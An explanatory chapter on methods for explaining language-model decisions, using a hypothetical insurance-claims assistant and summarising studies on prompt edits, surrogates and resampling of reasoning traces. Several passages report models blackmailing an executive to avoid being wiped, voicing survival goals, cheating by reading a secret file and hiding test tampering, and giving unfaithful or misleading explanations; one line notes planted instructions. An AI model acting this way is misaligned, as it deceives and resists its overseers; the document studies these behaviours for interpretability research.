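The manager asked why the assistant refused rather than paid. One natural answer is a small edit to the context that would have led it to pay. In *CELL your Model*, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024) search for such edits automatically. In one of their examples, a model responds to a question about right-wing conservatism by saying that political trends are complex. When they remove "right-wing" from the question, the model's response contradicts its first one.

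They state the task as a minimisation:

$$\min_x f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x_0, y_0, y) \ge \delta$$

Here $x_0$ and $y_0$ are the original prompt and response, and $x$ and $y$ are the edited prompt and its response. The function $f$ measures how much the prompt has changed, and $g$ measures how strongly the new response contrasts with the old one. The user chooses $g$, which could measure contradiction, for example, or how much less helpful the new response is. The search looks for the smallest edit that makes the contrast reach a chosen threshold, $\delta$.

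CELL splits the prompt into short chunks, blanks some out, and uses a small language model to fill in the blanks. It runs each edited prompt, scores the response, and continues from the most promising edits. A simpler version tries every chunk in turn, keeps the best edit, and starts again with the remaining chunks, which could take 5,050 runs for 100 chunks. CELL mixes new edits with variations on earlier ones and stops after a number of runs set by the user. On news articles, the number of runs levelled off as the articles got longer.

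Luss and colleagues tested CELL on Llama 3.1 8B with 500 prompts about moral questions. For 75% to 85% of the prompts, depending on the temperature, CELL found an edit that made the model contradict its original response. Asking a language model to write the edit instead worked only 12% to 15% of the time, but it had one attempt at each prompt, while CELL could make many. In a related test in which CELL changed the prompts two words at a time, it altered about a quarter of the words on average, so the edits were not tiny.

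A more serious problem arises when the model samples its answers, because CELL scores only one response to each edited prompt. If the claims assistant pays in 35% of runs anyway, ten edits that have no effect would still produce at least one payment about 99% of the time, just as ten runs of the unchanged file would. A useless edit would then look like the reason for the refusal. Some of CELL's successes may have come about this way, especially at high temperatures. The insurer can easily check for this by letting the search suggest an edit, then running the original and edited files 40 times each and comparing the refusal rates.

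A person also needs to read the filled-in text, because two fluent replacements can change different facts. A small language model asked to replace "old-looking" might produce "large", or it might produce "wine", which would make the stain unrelated to water.

### Using a stand-in for the model

Perturbation methods can take hundreds or thousands of runs for one explanation, so researchers have looked for ways to shift some of the work to a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. C-LIME's linear equation is one example.

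Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, also fit a linear equation, but theirs predicts how much the output changes from the original. They remove or replace words in the prompt and measure the change in the output with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least total shift in meaning needed to turn one text into the other. They give more weight to prompts closer to the original. They used between 32 and 1,024 altered prompts for each explanation.

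For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the equation accounted for about 70% of the variation in the outputs of three models. The fit was best with only 32 altered prompts, which may be a sign of overfitting, because an equation with several adjustable weights can easily fit a small number of points. The explanations were also rather unstable. When Dehghani and colleagues added one unimportant token to the end of ten prompts, the sets of important words before and after overlapped by only 0.44 for Claude 2.1 and 0.62 for GPT-3.5, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. These models are long out of date, but the check is still worth copying, because the details of an explanation are unreliable if an irrelevant addition changes it.

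Another option is to explain a cheap model's answers and apply the explanations to an expensive model. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues calculate that explaining GPT-4o's answers to 50 questions, with 1,000 altered inputs each, would cost over $100. They instead use small open models as proxies, subject to two checks. First, on a sample of up to 50 inputs, the proxy's explanations must predict the expensive model's behaviour at least 90% as well as explanations made directly from that model. Then, for each new input, the two models must give the same answer.

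Across 12 models, explanations from proxies that passed these checks were over 90% as accurate as direct explanations and cost up to 88% less. Liu and colleagues also added misleading examples to GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy on a sentiment test fell below 80%, then used explanations to choose which examples to remove. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with direct ones, compared with 87.1% after random removals.

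The method assumes that different models respond to the same things, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Rauba and colleagues ranked words by importance for seven models and compared the rankings. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. This doesn't directly contradict Liu and colleagues, because swapping synonyms often has effects too small to measure, and noise lowers the correlations. But it is a reason not to assume that models are similar. For example, two claims assistants could both refuse the burst-pipe file, one because of the stain and the other because the claimant reported the leak late. Liu and colleagues also expect proxies to do worse on problems that demand complex reasoning, which many people now use the strongest models for.

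A proxy is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist. The insurer could try thousands of edits on a small model running on its own machines, pick the five that change the answer most, and test those on the real assistant.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs no new queries after training. They collect prompts and responses from the model and train a network to give each pair an "energy", a number that is low when the response fits the prompt. (This is unrelated to the energy distance in DBSA.) They use this network to train another, which picks out the prompt sentences that seem to have influenced a given sentence in the response. Training takes 20,000 queries, while their version of LIME takes 1,000 for each prompt, so the new method uses fewer queries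 in total after 20 prompts.

They tested it by giving the model only the chosen sentences, and then everything except the chosen sentences. If the choice was good, the model should still produce the original output in the first test but not in the second. They scored this by whether the new text implied the original sentence. For Llama 3.1 8B writing short biographies, the score was 0.620 with only the chosen sentences and 0.512 without them, a gap of 0.108. LIME's gap was 0.131, and choosing sentences at random gave −0.244. When they scored how similar the sentences were instead, LIME did much better (0.301 against 0.023).

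This is a respectable result for a method that needs no new queries. The network has learned which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences. It doesn't change the claim file and observe what happens, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the results as observational, not causal. An insurer with 50,000 files could use the method to decide which ones to investigate, but for a dispute over one refusal, 80 runs with and without the stain would be better evidence.

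### When a fact appears twice, or two facts work together

Removing one part at a time can give a badly wrong answer if the file states the same fact twice. Suppose the adjuster's note and the claimant's letter both mention the old-looking stain. Deleting either mention alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. Both mentions get a score of zero, and the manager concludes that the stain doesn't matter. Deleting both would have cut the refusal rate from 65% to 5%.

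The opposite can happen when two passages matter only in combination. The stain may lead to a refusal only because the policy excludes slow leaks. Deleting either the stain or the exclusion then lowers the rate by 60 points. Added together, the two scores come to 120 points, although deleting both passages lowers the rate by only 60. The table compares the two situations, again with invented refusal rates:

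| What remains in the file | Two mentions of the stain | The stain and the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both passages | 65% | 65% |
| Only one of them | 65% | 5% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% |

Some methods try to divide the credit more fairly using Shapley values from game theory, which one version of MExGen approximates. A passage's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which someone could add the passages to the file. With two mentions of the stain, whichever comes first adds 60 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 30. With the stain and the exclusion, whichever comes first adds nothing and the other adds 60, so each again gets 30. The scores now add up correctly, but they are the same in both cases, even though an adjuster would have to remove both mentions to change the outcome in the first case and could remove either passage in the second.

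Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that repetition is a major problem for explanations, because long contexts are full of restated instructions and overlapping documents. They are mostly concerned that repeated text gets too much credit. If three retrieved documents copy the same claim, an explanation that credits all three gives a false impression of independent support. An attacker could also plant an instruction several times to make it look like a legitimate influence.

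Their method, RISE, scores each part $C_i$ by the information it gives about the output $T$ that the rest of the context doesn't already provide:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, T \mid \text{the rest of the context})$$

It then divides each score by the total. The results are reportedly more stable than those of ordinary perturbation methods when the context contains repetition.

Sengupta and colleagues prove that, by this definition, two exact copies both score zero because each adds nothing to the other. They present this as an advantage, but it is the same blind spot as in the stain example. It also conflicts with their own example of someone who asks the way to a café and hears the same correct directions from two people. They want the explanation to credit the first person, but their result gives both people zero. They also state that adding redundant material leaves the scores of the original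 parts unchanged, but adding an exact copy of an important passage reduces that passage's score to zero. RISE may be useful for finding text that the context could do without, but a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignored the information.

When a file repeats a fact, the clerk should remove every mention of it together instead of deleting one passage. To test the stain, the clerk should first search the file for every reference to it, including paraphrases such as "discoloured patch". If the refusal rate falls once they are all removed, the clerk can put them back one at a time to see whether any single mention is enough to raise it again. The claimant's name should likewise be changed throughout the file. A program that changes one occurrence at a time, as DBSA does, would leave the claimant with two names, and the assistant might well treat that as suspicious.

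The insurer has to test combinations of passages that may work together, as it did earlier with the policy edition and the model version. A linear equation such as C-LIME's or gSMILE's won't reveal by itself that passages work together, because it gives each passage one fixed effect whatever else the file contains. The insurer can't test every combination, since 60 sentences already form 1,770 pairs, but four passages have only 16 combinations, which take 640 runs at 40 runs each. The best passages to test together are a fact and the rule that makes it relevant, such as the stain and the exclusion for slow leaks.

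## Resampling a run to find where the outcome was settled

Deleting the sentence about the stain lowers the refusal rate across many runs of the file, but the insurer still doesn't know where Monday's run turned towards refusal. It can find that point by resampling. The insurer keeps the first part of the run exactly as the model wrote it, generates the rest many times and counts the answers, then repeats this from later points in the run.

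### Cutting up Monday's run

Suppose for now that the insurer can read the model's full reasoning trace and send back part of it for the model to continue. The clerk splits Monday's trace into sentences and generates 100 runs from the original context alone. Next, the clerk adds the first sentence of the trace, generates another 100 runs, and carries on in this way to the end. With invented results:

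| Last sentence kept from Monday's trace | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| "The claimant reports a burst pipe, and the adjuster noted an old-looking stain." | 66 |
| "The stain suggests that the damage predates the policy." | 92 |
| "The policy does not cover earlier damage." | 94 |
| "I should refuse the claim." | 100 |

The summary made no detectable difference to the refusal rate. The sentence about the damage predating the policy raised the rate by 26 points, with a 95% interval of about 15 to 37, and the rate then levelled off. Refusal was already very likely before the sentence "I should refuse the claim", which a reader might have picked as the moment of decision.

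The manager can now say that Monday's run was likely to end in refusal once the model had written that the damage predated the policy. The outcome still depended partly on chance, since eight in 100 runs continued from that sentence ended in payment. Chance also played a part earlier in the run, because nothing in the table explains why the model wrote the sentence.

The 66% is an average over everything the model could have written next. Suppose that it makes the same point about earlier damage in half of the runs from that cut, and that those runs end in refusal 92% of the time. The other half must then end in refusal 40% of the time, because

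$$0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.66$$

So Monday's run could just as easily have moved 26 points towards payment, and the rerun may have done so. Rises and falls always balance across the possible next sentences, so resampling can't explain why the rate starts at 65%. To explain that, the insurer has to change the context, for example by deleting the mention of the stain from the adjuster's note and counting how often the model still writes that the damage predates the policy.

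### From tokens to sentences

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled one GPT-3.5 answer at every token. At each position, they listed the tokens with at least a 5% chance of coming next, generated 30 continuations from each, and weighted the results by that token's probability.

For one question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model named Mia Sara instead. Almost all the continuations after that ended in the wrong answer. The model had been quite unsure at the start, but it would have looked nearly certain to someone who read only the end of the text.

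Some of these turning points looked trivial. In one maths problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". But many answers had no turning point. A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining letters, in 43% of answers to exam questions and in none of the answers to a puzzle about coin flips. These percentages are rough because Bigelow and colleagues tested only 30 questions per task, since analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

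Resampling at every token would be impractical for the long traces of reasoning models. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) cut the trace after each sentence instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and ten hard maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace and generated 100 continuations from each cut.

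In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for 20, counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the 12th, then jumped at the 13th, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and check. Across all 20 traces, sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than those in which it did calculations.

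A method that takes less compute is to stop the model after each sentence and make it answer at once. In the binary problem, this didn't reveal the importance of the 13th sentence, because the model had selected the conversion but hadn't yet carried it out. Unlike resampling, which measures the answers the model is likely to reach if it continues, forcing an answer measures only what it would output if it had to stop there.

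*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) used forced answers to study three newer open models. In the traces examined most closely, the largest jump in the model's confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so one sentence usually stood out. That sentence often came long before the end of the reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 reached its final answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%, depending on the task. Much of the later text rechecked the answer without changing it. The researchers left out traces in which reasoning made little difference to the model's confidence, so such clear jumps may be less common in general.

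### What to compare a sentence with

The 26-point rise in the claim file understates how much Monday's sentence mattered. It compares runs that contain the sentence with runs that may contain it, since half of the runs from the earlier cut make the same point again. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use embeddings to discard continuations whose next sentence is too similar to the original. They define the importance of sentence $S_i$ as

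$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the model continues from $S_i$, $A'$ is the answer when it continues from just before $S_i$, and $T_i$ is the sentence it writes there instead. The symbol $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

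$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. For the claim file, $Q$ is 92% refusal and 8% payment, and $P$ is 40% and 60%. The importance is

$$0.40 \ln\frac{0.40}{0.92} + 0.60 \ln\frac{0.60}{0.08} \approx 0.88$$

The filter checks only the next sentence, and the model may return to the idea later. Suppose that in 20 of the 50 runs that first wrote something different, the model later wrote that the damage predated the policy, and 17 of those runs ended in refusal. In the other 30, the idea never appeared, and only three ended in refusal. A test that counted all 50 runs as lacking the idea would report a 40% refusal rate without it, even though the idea appeared in 20 of them.

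| Runs compared with the 92% | Refusal rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs from the cut before the sentence | 66% | 0.27 |
| The 50 whose next sentence has a different meaning | 40% | 0.88 |
| The 30 in which the idea never appears | 10% | 1.96 |

Editing a finished trace has a similar problem. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that the researchers often learned little from changing a single important step, because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

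Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with returning ideas by cutting the run again each time:

1. Cut the run just before the sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, cut the run there and generate again.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears, or after a set number of attempts.

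The idea's resilience is the number of times it comes back. Macar and colleagues then calculate the idea's importance from the runs in which it never appears, and call the result "counterfactual++ importance".

This measure is also biased, because runs that never mention an idea may differ in other ways. For example, a run that mostly discusses the fresh split in the pipe is less likely to mention earlier damage and more likely to end in payment. The bias is worst for sentences close to the final answer. A run that never contains anything like "I should refuse the claim" will seldom end in refusal, so that sentence would score very highly even though it did little to cause the outcome.

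Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object to KL divergence itself. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a sentence pushed the run towards an answer or away from it, and it can rise because of shifts among irrelevant answers. They also point out that the filter works badly when the model nearly always writes the same next sentence, since few alternatives are left to compare. They instead use the change in the probability of the run's final answer. For a choice between refusing and paying, that is easier to understand, and the insurer can report it alongside the rate among runs that took a different turn.

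### Did the stated motive drive the action?

Macar and colleagues applied their method to a scenario in which some models resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to have it wiped, and that Kyle is having an affair. Some runs end with Alex threatening to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. The traces often include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which appear to state the model's motive.

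Researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models and generated 100 continuations from every sentence. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest kind to remove, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Removing them made almost no difference to the outcome, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model that resorted to blackmail in half of its runs, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a change of about four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing a threat, had a larger effect.

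The simpler importance measure had given similar scores to every kind of sentence, so the contrast appeared only after Macar and colleagues accounted for ideas that returned during resampling. The high score for plans may partly reflect the bias described above, since a run with no plan to threaten Kyle will rarely contain a threat. The very low score for survival statements is more convincing, because the same bias would tend to exaggerate their effect if they usually accompanied blackmail.

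However, this result is about the sentences a model writes, which may not reveal its motives. A model could act to avoid being wiped without ever writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and say it doesn't settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models.

### Sentences from outside the run

The clerk could write "The pipe probably burst overnight" into Monday's trace and see what happens, instead of waiting for the model to change course. Macar and colleagues tested whether edits like this work. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan into traces from the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Some sentences were handwritten, while others came from a different model or another run of the same model. For comparison, they resampled at the chosen point until the model itself wrote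 a sentence with the intended meaning.

The outside sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model itself wrote at that point had much larger effects, sometimes eliminating blackmail. In the blackmail traces, the model continued as if the sentence weren't there after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, but after only 11.4% of its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that the model ignores or corrects outside sentences because they don't fit the surrounding text.

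The sentences also differed in content. A typical handwritten one was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could fit anywhere, while the model's own included "However, that's speculative", a response to a particular far-fetched idea. The advantage of the model's own sentences may come partly from their relevance. The pattern also reversed in maths problems, where the model ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of its own. For a decision like the insurer's, it is still safer to generate several continuations and keep one in which the model generates a sentence stating that the pipe burst overnight. If a handwritten sentence has no effect, that is weak evidence that the idea doesn't matter.

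### A hint that never appears in the trace

Part of the context can also influence a run without appearing in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each of these, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

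They then removed the hint from the question, added the first sentence of the trace after it, and generated 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. Because the hint was gone, it could affect the answer only through the text it had helped to produce.

As Macar and colleagues transplanted more of the trace, the rate of the hinted answer usually climbed gradually, and no single sentence caused most of the rise. The model didn't reject the transplanted reasoning as nonsense. Across all runs, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is about to reconsider, appeared 30% less often with the hint. They conclude that the hint "nudged" many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to double-check.

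The climb alone doesn't prove this, because every selected trace ended in the hinted answer, so the rate had to rise towards 100% by the end whatever the cause. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would have been a useful comparison. The gradual shape of the climb is more informative, because it counts against a single bad step. The 40 questions are also unrepresentative, since the model usually keeps its original answer despite a hint of this kind.

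If the adjuster's tone had influenced Monday's run in the same way, the clerk's table would have shown a slow rise with no clear step. The clerk could test this by replacing the note with a neutral one, transplanting Monday's trace sentence by sentence, and checking how much of the rise remains.

### Names on a résumé

The same study includes a case closer to the insurer's. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept the résumé the same and changed only the name, to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Models virtually never mention race or gender in their reasoning on such tasks. The researchers picked eight résumés on which the answers varied, averaging 46% "yes".

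A study of résumé screening generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name and continued each trace only once from every sentence, rather than resampling a few traces heavily. It then averaged the results across similar sentences. Sentences saying that the question was only "whether to interview" the candidate often raised the chance of a "yes", by 7.5 percentage points on one résumé. On another, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

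Resampling was essential here because counting which sentences go with which answers would have ranked "Therefore, the answer is no" among the most influential. That sentence comes before a "no" 99% of the time, but it has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the answer.

The name influenced which of these remarks the model made. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men also tended to affect the decision more positively, although the correlation was modest (0.25).

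Macar and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the name's effect on the decision passed through the trace. They predicted each decision from the name alone, and then from the name together with 16 yes-or-no variables recording which kinds of sentence appeared in the trace. They estimated that, on average across the eight résumés, 77.5% of the effect passed through the trace. For example, if one group of names got 10 percentage points more interviews than another, a gap of 2.25 points would remain after accounting for the sentences.

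This percentage is weaker evidence than the sentence effects because it comes from a regression rather than resampling. The result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. The percentage would also be too high if any of the 16 variables recorded sentences that only announced the verdict, because a verdict carries the effect of everything before it. Still, a trace can transmit a bias without mentioning it, so an insurer worried that claimants' names bias the assistant should compare the arguments it makes for different names, as well as searching the traces for references to ethnicity.

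### The number of runs it takes

The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence takes 14,400 runs for one trace. If each run generates half a trace on average, the total is about 30 million tokens, or $300 at $10 per million. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises the method for this expense and for failing to isolate how one sentence affects another.

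Reading the trace to pick out the important sentence takes far less computation than resampling, but it is unreliable. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a model twice wrote, in very similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first statement did not change its chance of reaching its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to find the important sentences in a set of maths traces, the best one did better than chance but got only about a ninth of the highest score that the noise in the data would have allowed.

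Making fewer cuts is a better way to save money. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied an open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that had to find a secret number but could cheat by reading it from a file. They resampled two traces at every tenth paragraph, and these few widely spaced cuts were enough to show that the outcome depended heavily on how the trace began, even though the model, when it considered cheating in its first trace, typically did so 88% of the way through. The cheating rate stayed high throughout one trace and fell almost to zero within 30 paragraphs in the other. Two different opening paragraphs alone led to cheating in 65% and 38% of runs.

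With fewer runs at each cut, a chance difference is easier to mistake for a real one. In another study, Singh and colleagues resampled two of DeepSeek R1's traces 50 times before and after each sentence to find out why the model hid evidence of tampering with a test. The largest effect they report is 0.207, for a sentence noting that an earlier copy of the model had already done the tampering. With 50 runs on each side and a rate near 50%, chance alone would produce a difference of about that size somewhere in a few dozen sentences. They acknowledge that two traces are a limited sample, and their stronger evidence comes from changing the prompt. As with the earlier sentence deletions, the clerk should confirm any apparent jump with fresh runs.

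Du and colleagues reduce false alarms by fitting a line made of flat stretches to the whole series of rates. They count a step between stretches only if they are at least 95% sure that it exceeds ten percentage points. By this standard, fewer than one sentence in 40 mattered in the maths traces of the small model they studied most.

### Why the answer has to vary

Most of the studies above chose questions on which the model's answers varied. If the assistant refused a file in 99% of runs from the start, no sentence could raise the rate noticeably and the graph would be flat. The context would already have settled the answer, so the insurer should go back to changing the context.

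Reasoning can be useful even when the graph is flat. Du and colleagues give the example of a long logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Each step may be necessary, but no step changes the odds of a correct answer, because the model would write an equivalent step in any run.

They also show that changing the context can flatten the graph. They asked a small model to judge moral dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting the answer. Without the cue, 58% of the traces contained at least one sentence that made a clear difference, compared with 15% with it. The method may also find less as models improve. When Du and colleagues turned on the same model's "thinking" mode for maths problems, the share of responses that were likely to be correct from the first step rose from 24% to 61%.

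### When the service doesn't accept a partial trace

The insurer probably can't do any of this with its actual assistant, since many closed services don't show the raw trace or let customers supply part of one. Singh and colleagues chose open models for their investigations because these allow a wider range of methods. The insurer could use substitutes, but with each it would be answering a somewhat different question.

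If the assistant works as an agent, the insurer can resample the run from points between its steps. Suppose the assistant looks up the claimant's earlier claims, then searches the policy documents, then decides. The clerk restores the saved conversation at the start and after each step, and generates the rest 100 times from each point. If the refusal rate is 65% at the start, 64% after the lookup and 90% after the search, the search is the turning point, because of either the model's query or the result it returned. To find out which, the clerk can keep the query and substitute a different result.

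*Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes this kind of test for an agent that searches for information. The researchers replay the agent's recorded steps, remove one of the ten documents that a search returned, and let the agent continue. They attribute any change in what it does next to the missing document. This inference is valid only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly with the document still there. For an assistant that samples its answers, the test needs many continuations with the document and many without it.

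*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that read a test file on its third turn and went on to fix a bug. In an alternative run from the same point, the agent read the documentation instead and failed. The paper warns that one such pair, however suggestive, doesn't establish what caused the difference.

Everything before the cut must also match the original. *StateGuard* (2026), which builds altered runs of data-analysis agents, discards any run that deviates from the recording before the chosen point. The insurer should do the same, and should replace live tools with recorded or simulated ones so that running 100 continuations doesn't send 100 payments. The main loss is detail, since replay can identify the step whose reasoning contains the turning point but not the exact sentence.

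With an open model, the insurer could cut a run at every sentence, but the run would come from a different model. The insurer could first check that the open model refuses the file about as often as its own assistant, and that deleting the stain has a similar effect on both. But Du and colleagues caution that the odds from a given partial trace may not carry over from one model to another. A blog post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, has smaller models continue the hinted traces from *Thought Branches* and reports that the bias carries over. That result doesn't show that the sentence that mattered in the open model's run also mattered in the assistant's run on Monday.

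The insurer could also split the assistant's work into two requests, one that summarises the evidence and one that gives a verdict based on the summary. It could then save any summary and generate 100 verdicts from it, even with a closed model. This would make future decisions easier to investigate, but the new assistant may refuse at a different rate from the old one, so its runs can't explain Monday's refusal.

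## Asking the model for its reasons and testing what it says

Editing the file and resampling both take many runs, while asking the assistant why it refused the claim takes only one. The reply might also include a factor that nobody at the insurer had thought to test. But the model samples its explanation token by token, just as it samples its answer, so the clerk may get a different reason each time.

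Suppose the clerk goes back to the 26 refusals from the 40 runs of Monday's file and asks the model in each conversation for its main reason. In this invented example, the model gives the old-looking stain 15 times, the claimant's delay in reporting the leak eight times, and the age of the pipe three times, although the file and the answer were the same in all 26 runs.

The assistant may have reached "refuse" in different ways in different runs, with each reply describing its own run correctly, or the runs may have been much alike and only the descriptions varied. To find out, the clerk can take one saved refusal and ask the same question at the end of it 26 times. If those replies also split about 15, eight and three, the spread probably comes from sampling the explanation, and a single reply is weak evidence about what happened in its run.

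The clerk should ask for reasons only after the model has given its verdict, because asking for them earlier would change the context and might change the refusal rate.

### Testing an explanation by prediction

Outsiders can test a model's explanation by checking whether it helps people predict the model's other answers. If the assistant refused because the stain looked old, someone who knows this should be better at predicting what it will do with a file in which the stain looks fresh. Testers show an observer a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and ask the observer to predict the model's answer to the second one. They then add the model's explanation and check whether the predictions improve. An explanation that improves them has what researchers call simulatability.

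Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models with 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions were short descriptions built from tables of data about people such as heart patients, bank customers or employees who might resign. The model had to answer yes or no. The two descriptions in a pair differed in one or two features, such as age or job. The other 1,000 pairs were dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five language models acted as observers.

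If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

$$NSG = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

The bottom line is the largest improvement possible, so a score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made the predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%:

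$$NSG = \frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347$$

In other words, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Scores for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some examples:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
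| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models scored worst, but among the commercial models size made no clear difference. The subject mattered more, with an average gain of 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on the driving dilemmas.

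Most of the errors remained even with the explanations. Some were unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always knew the model's most likely answer. For Gemma 3 27B, this observer would have scored 91.0%, compared with the actual 34.9%, so chance was not the main problem there. Chance would matter more for the insurer's assistant, which pays in 35% of runs of Monday's file. An observer should therefore predict the assistant's refusal rate on a new file, and the clerk should compare that prediction with a count of refusals over repeated runs.

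### Explanations that mislead

The last column of the table shows how often all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading" and report rates of 5% to 15%, depending on the model. The label is probably too strong for some of them, because the definition includes cases where the observers would have been wrong even without the explanation.

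In the clearest example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. When the women were in the car and the men were crossing, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

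Anyone who believed the principle stated in the explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly. But the models answered each question only once, and a model that chose at random would give different answers to the two versions half the time, so someone would have to run both versions many times to show that the models favoured women.

An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman with an executive job earned more than $50,000, and its explanation mentioned her job, hours, education and sex. It reversed the prediction when the description changed to a Black, divorced woman, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Both features changed at once, and the model again gave only one answer to each version, so the reversal doesn't show which feature mattered, if either did, but it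 is a good reason to test both.

### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

A sensible explanation might help observers no matter which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer.

In one pair of questions, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, and Sonnet's stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and education. In the second question, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five observers correctly predicted both models' second answers when shown each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

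The average difference was much smaller than this example suggests. The GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a normalized gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for other models' explanations. In the other four families, the advantage of a model's own explanations was between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. That may be right, but a model that gives a lot of weight to length of service could also tend to write about it without special access to its own workings.

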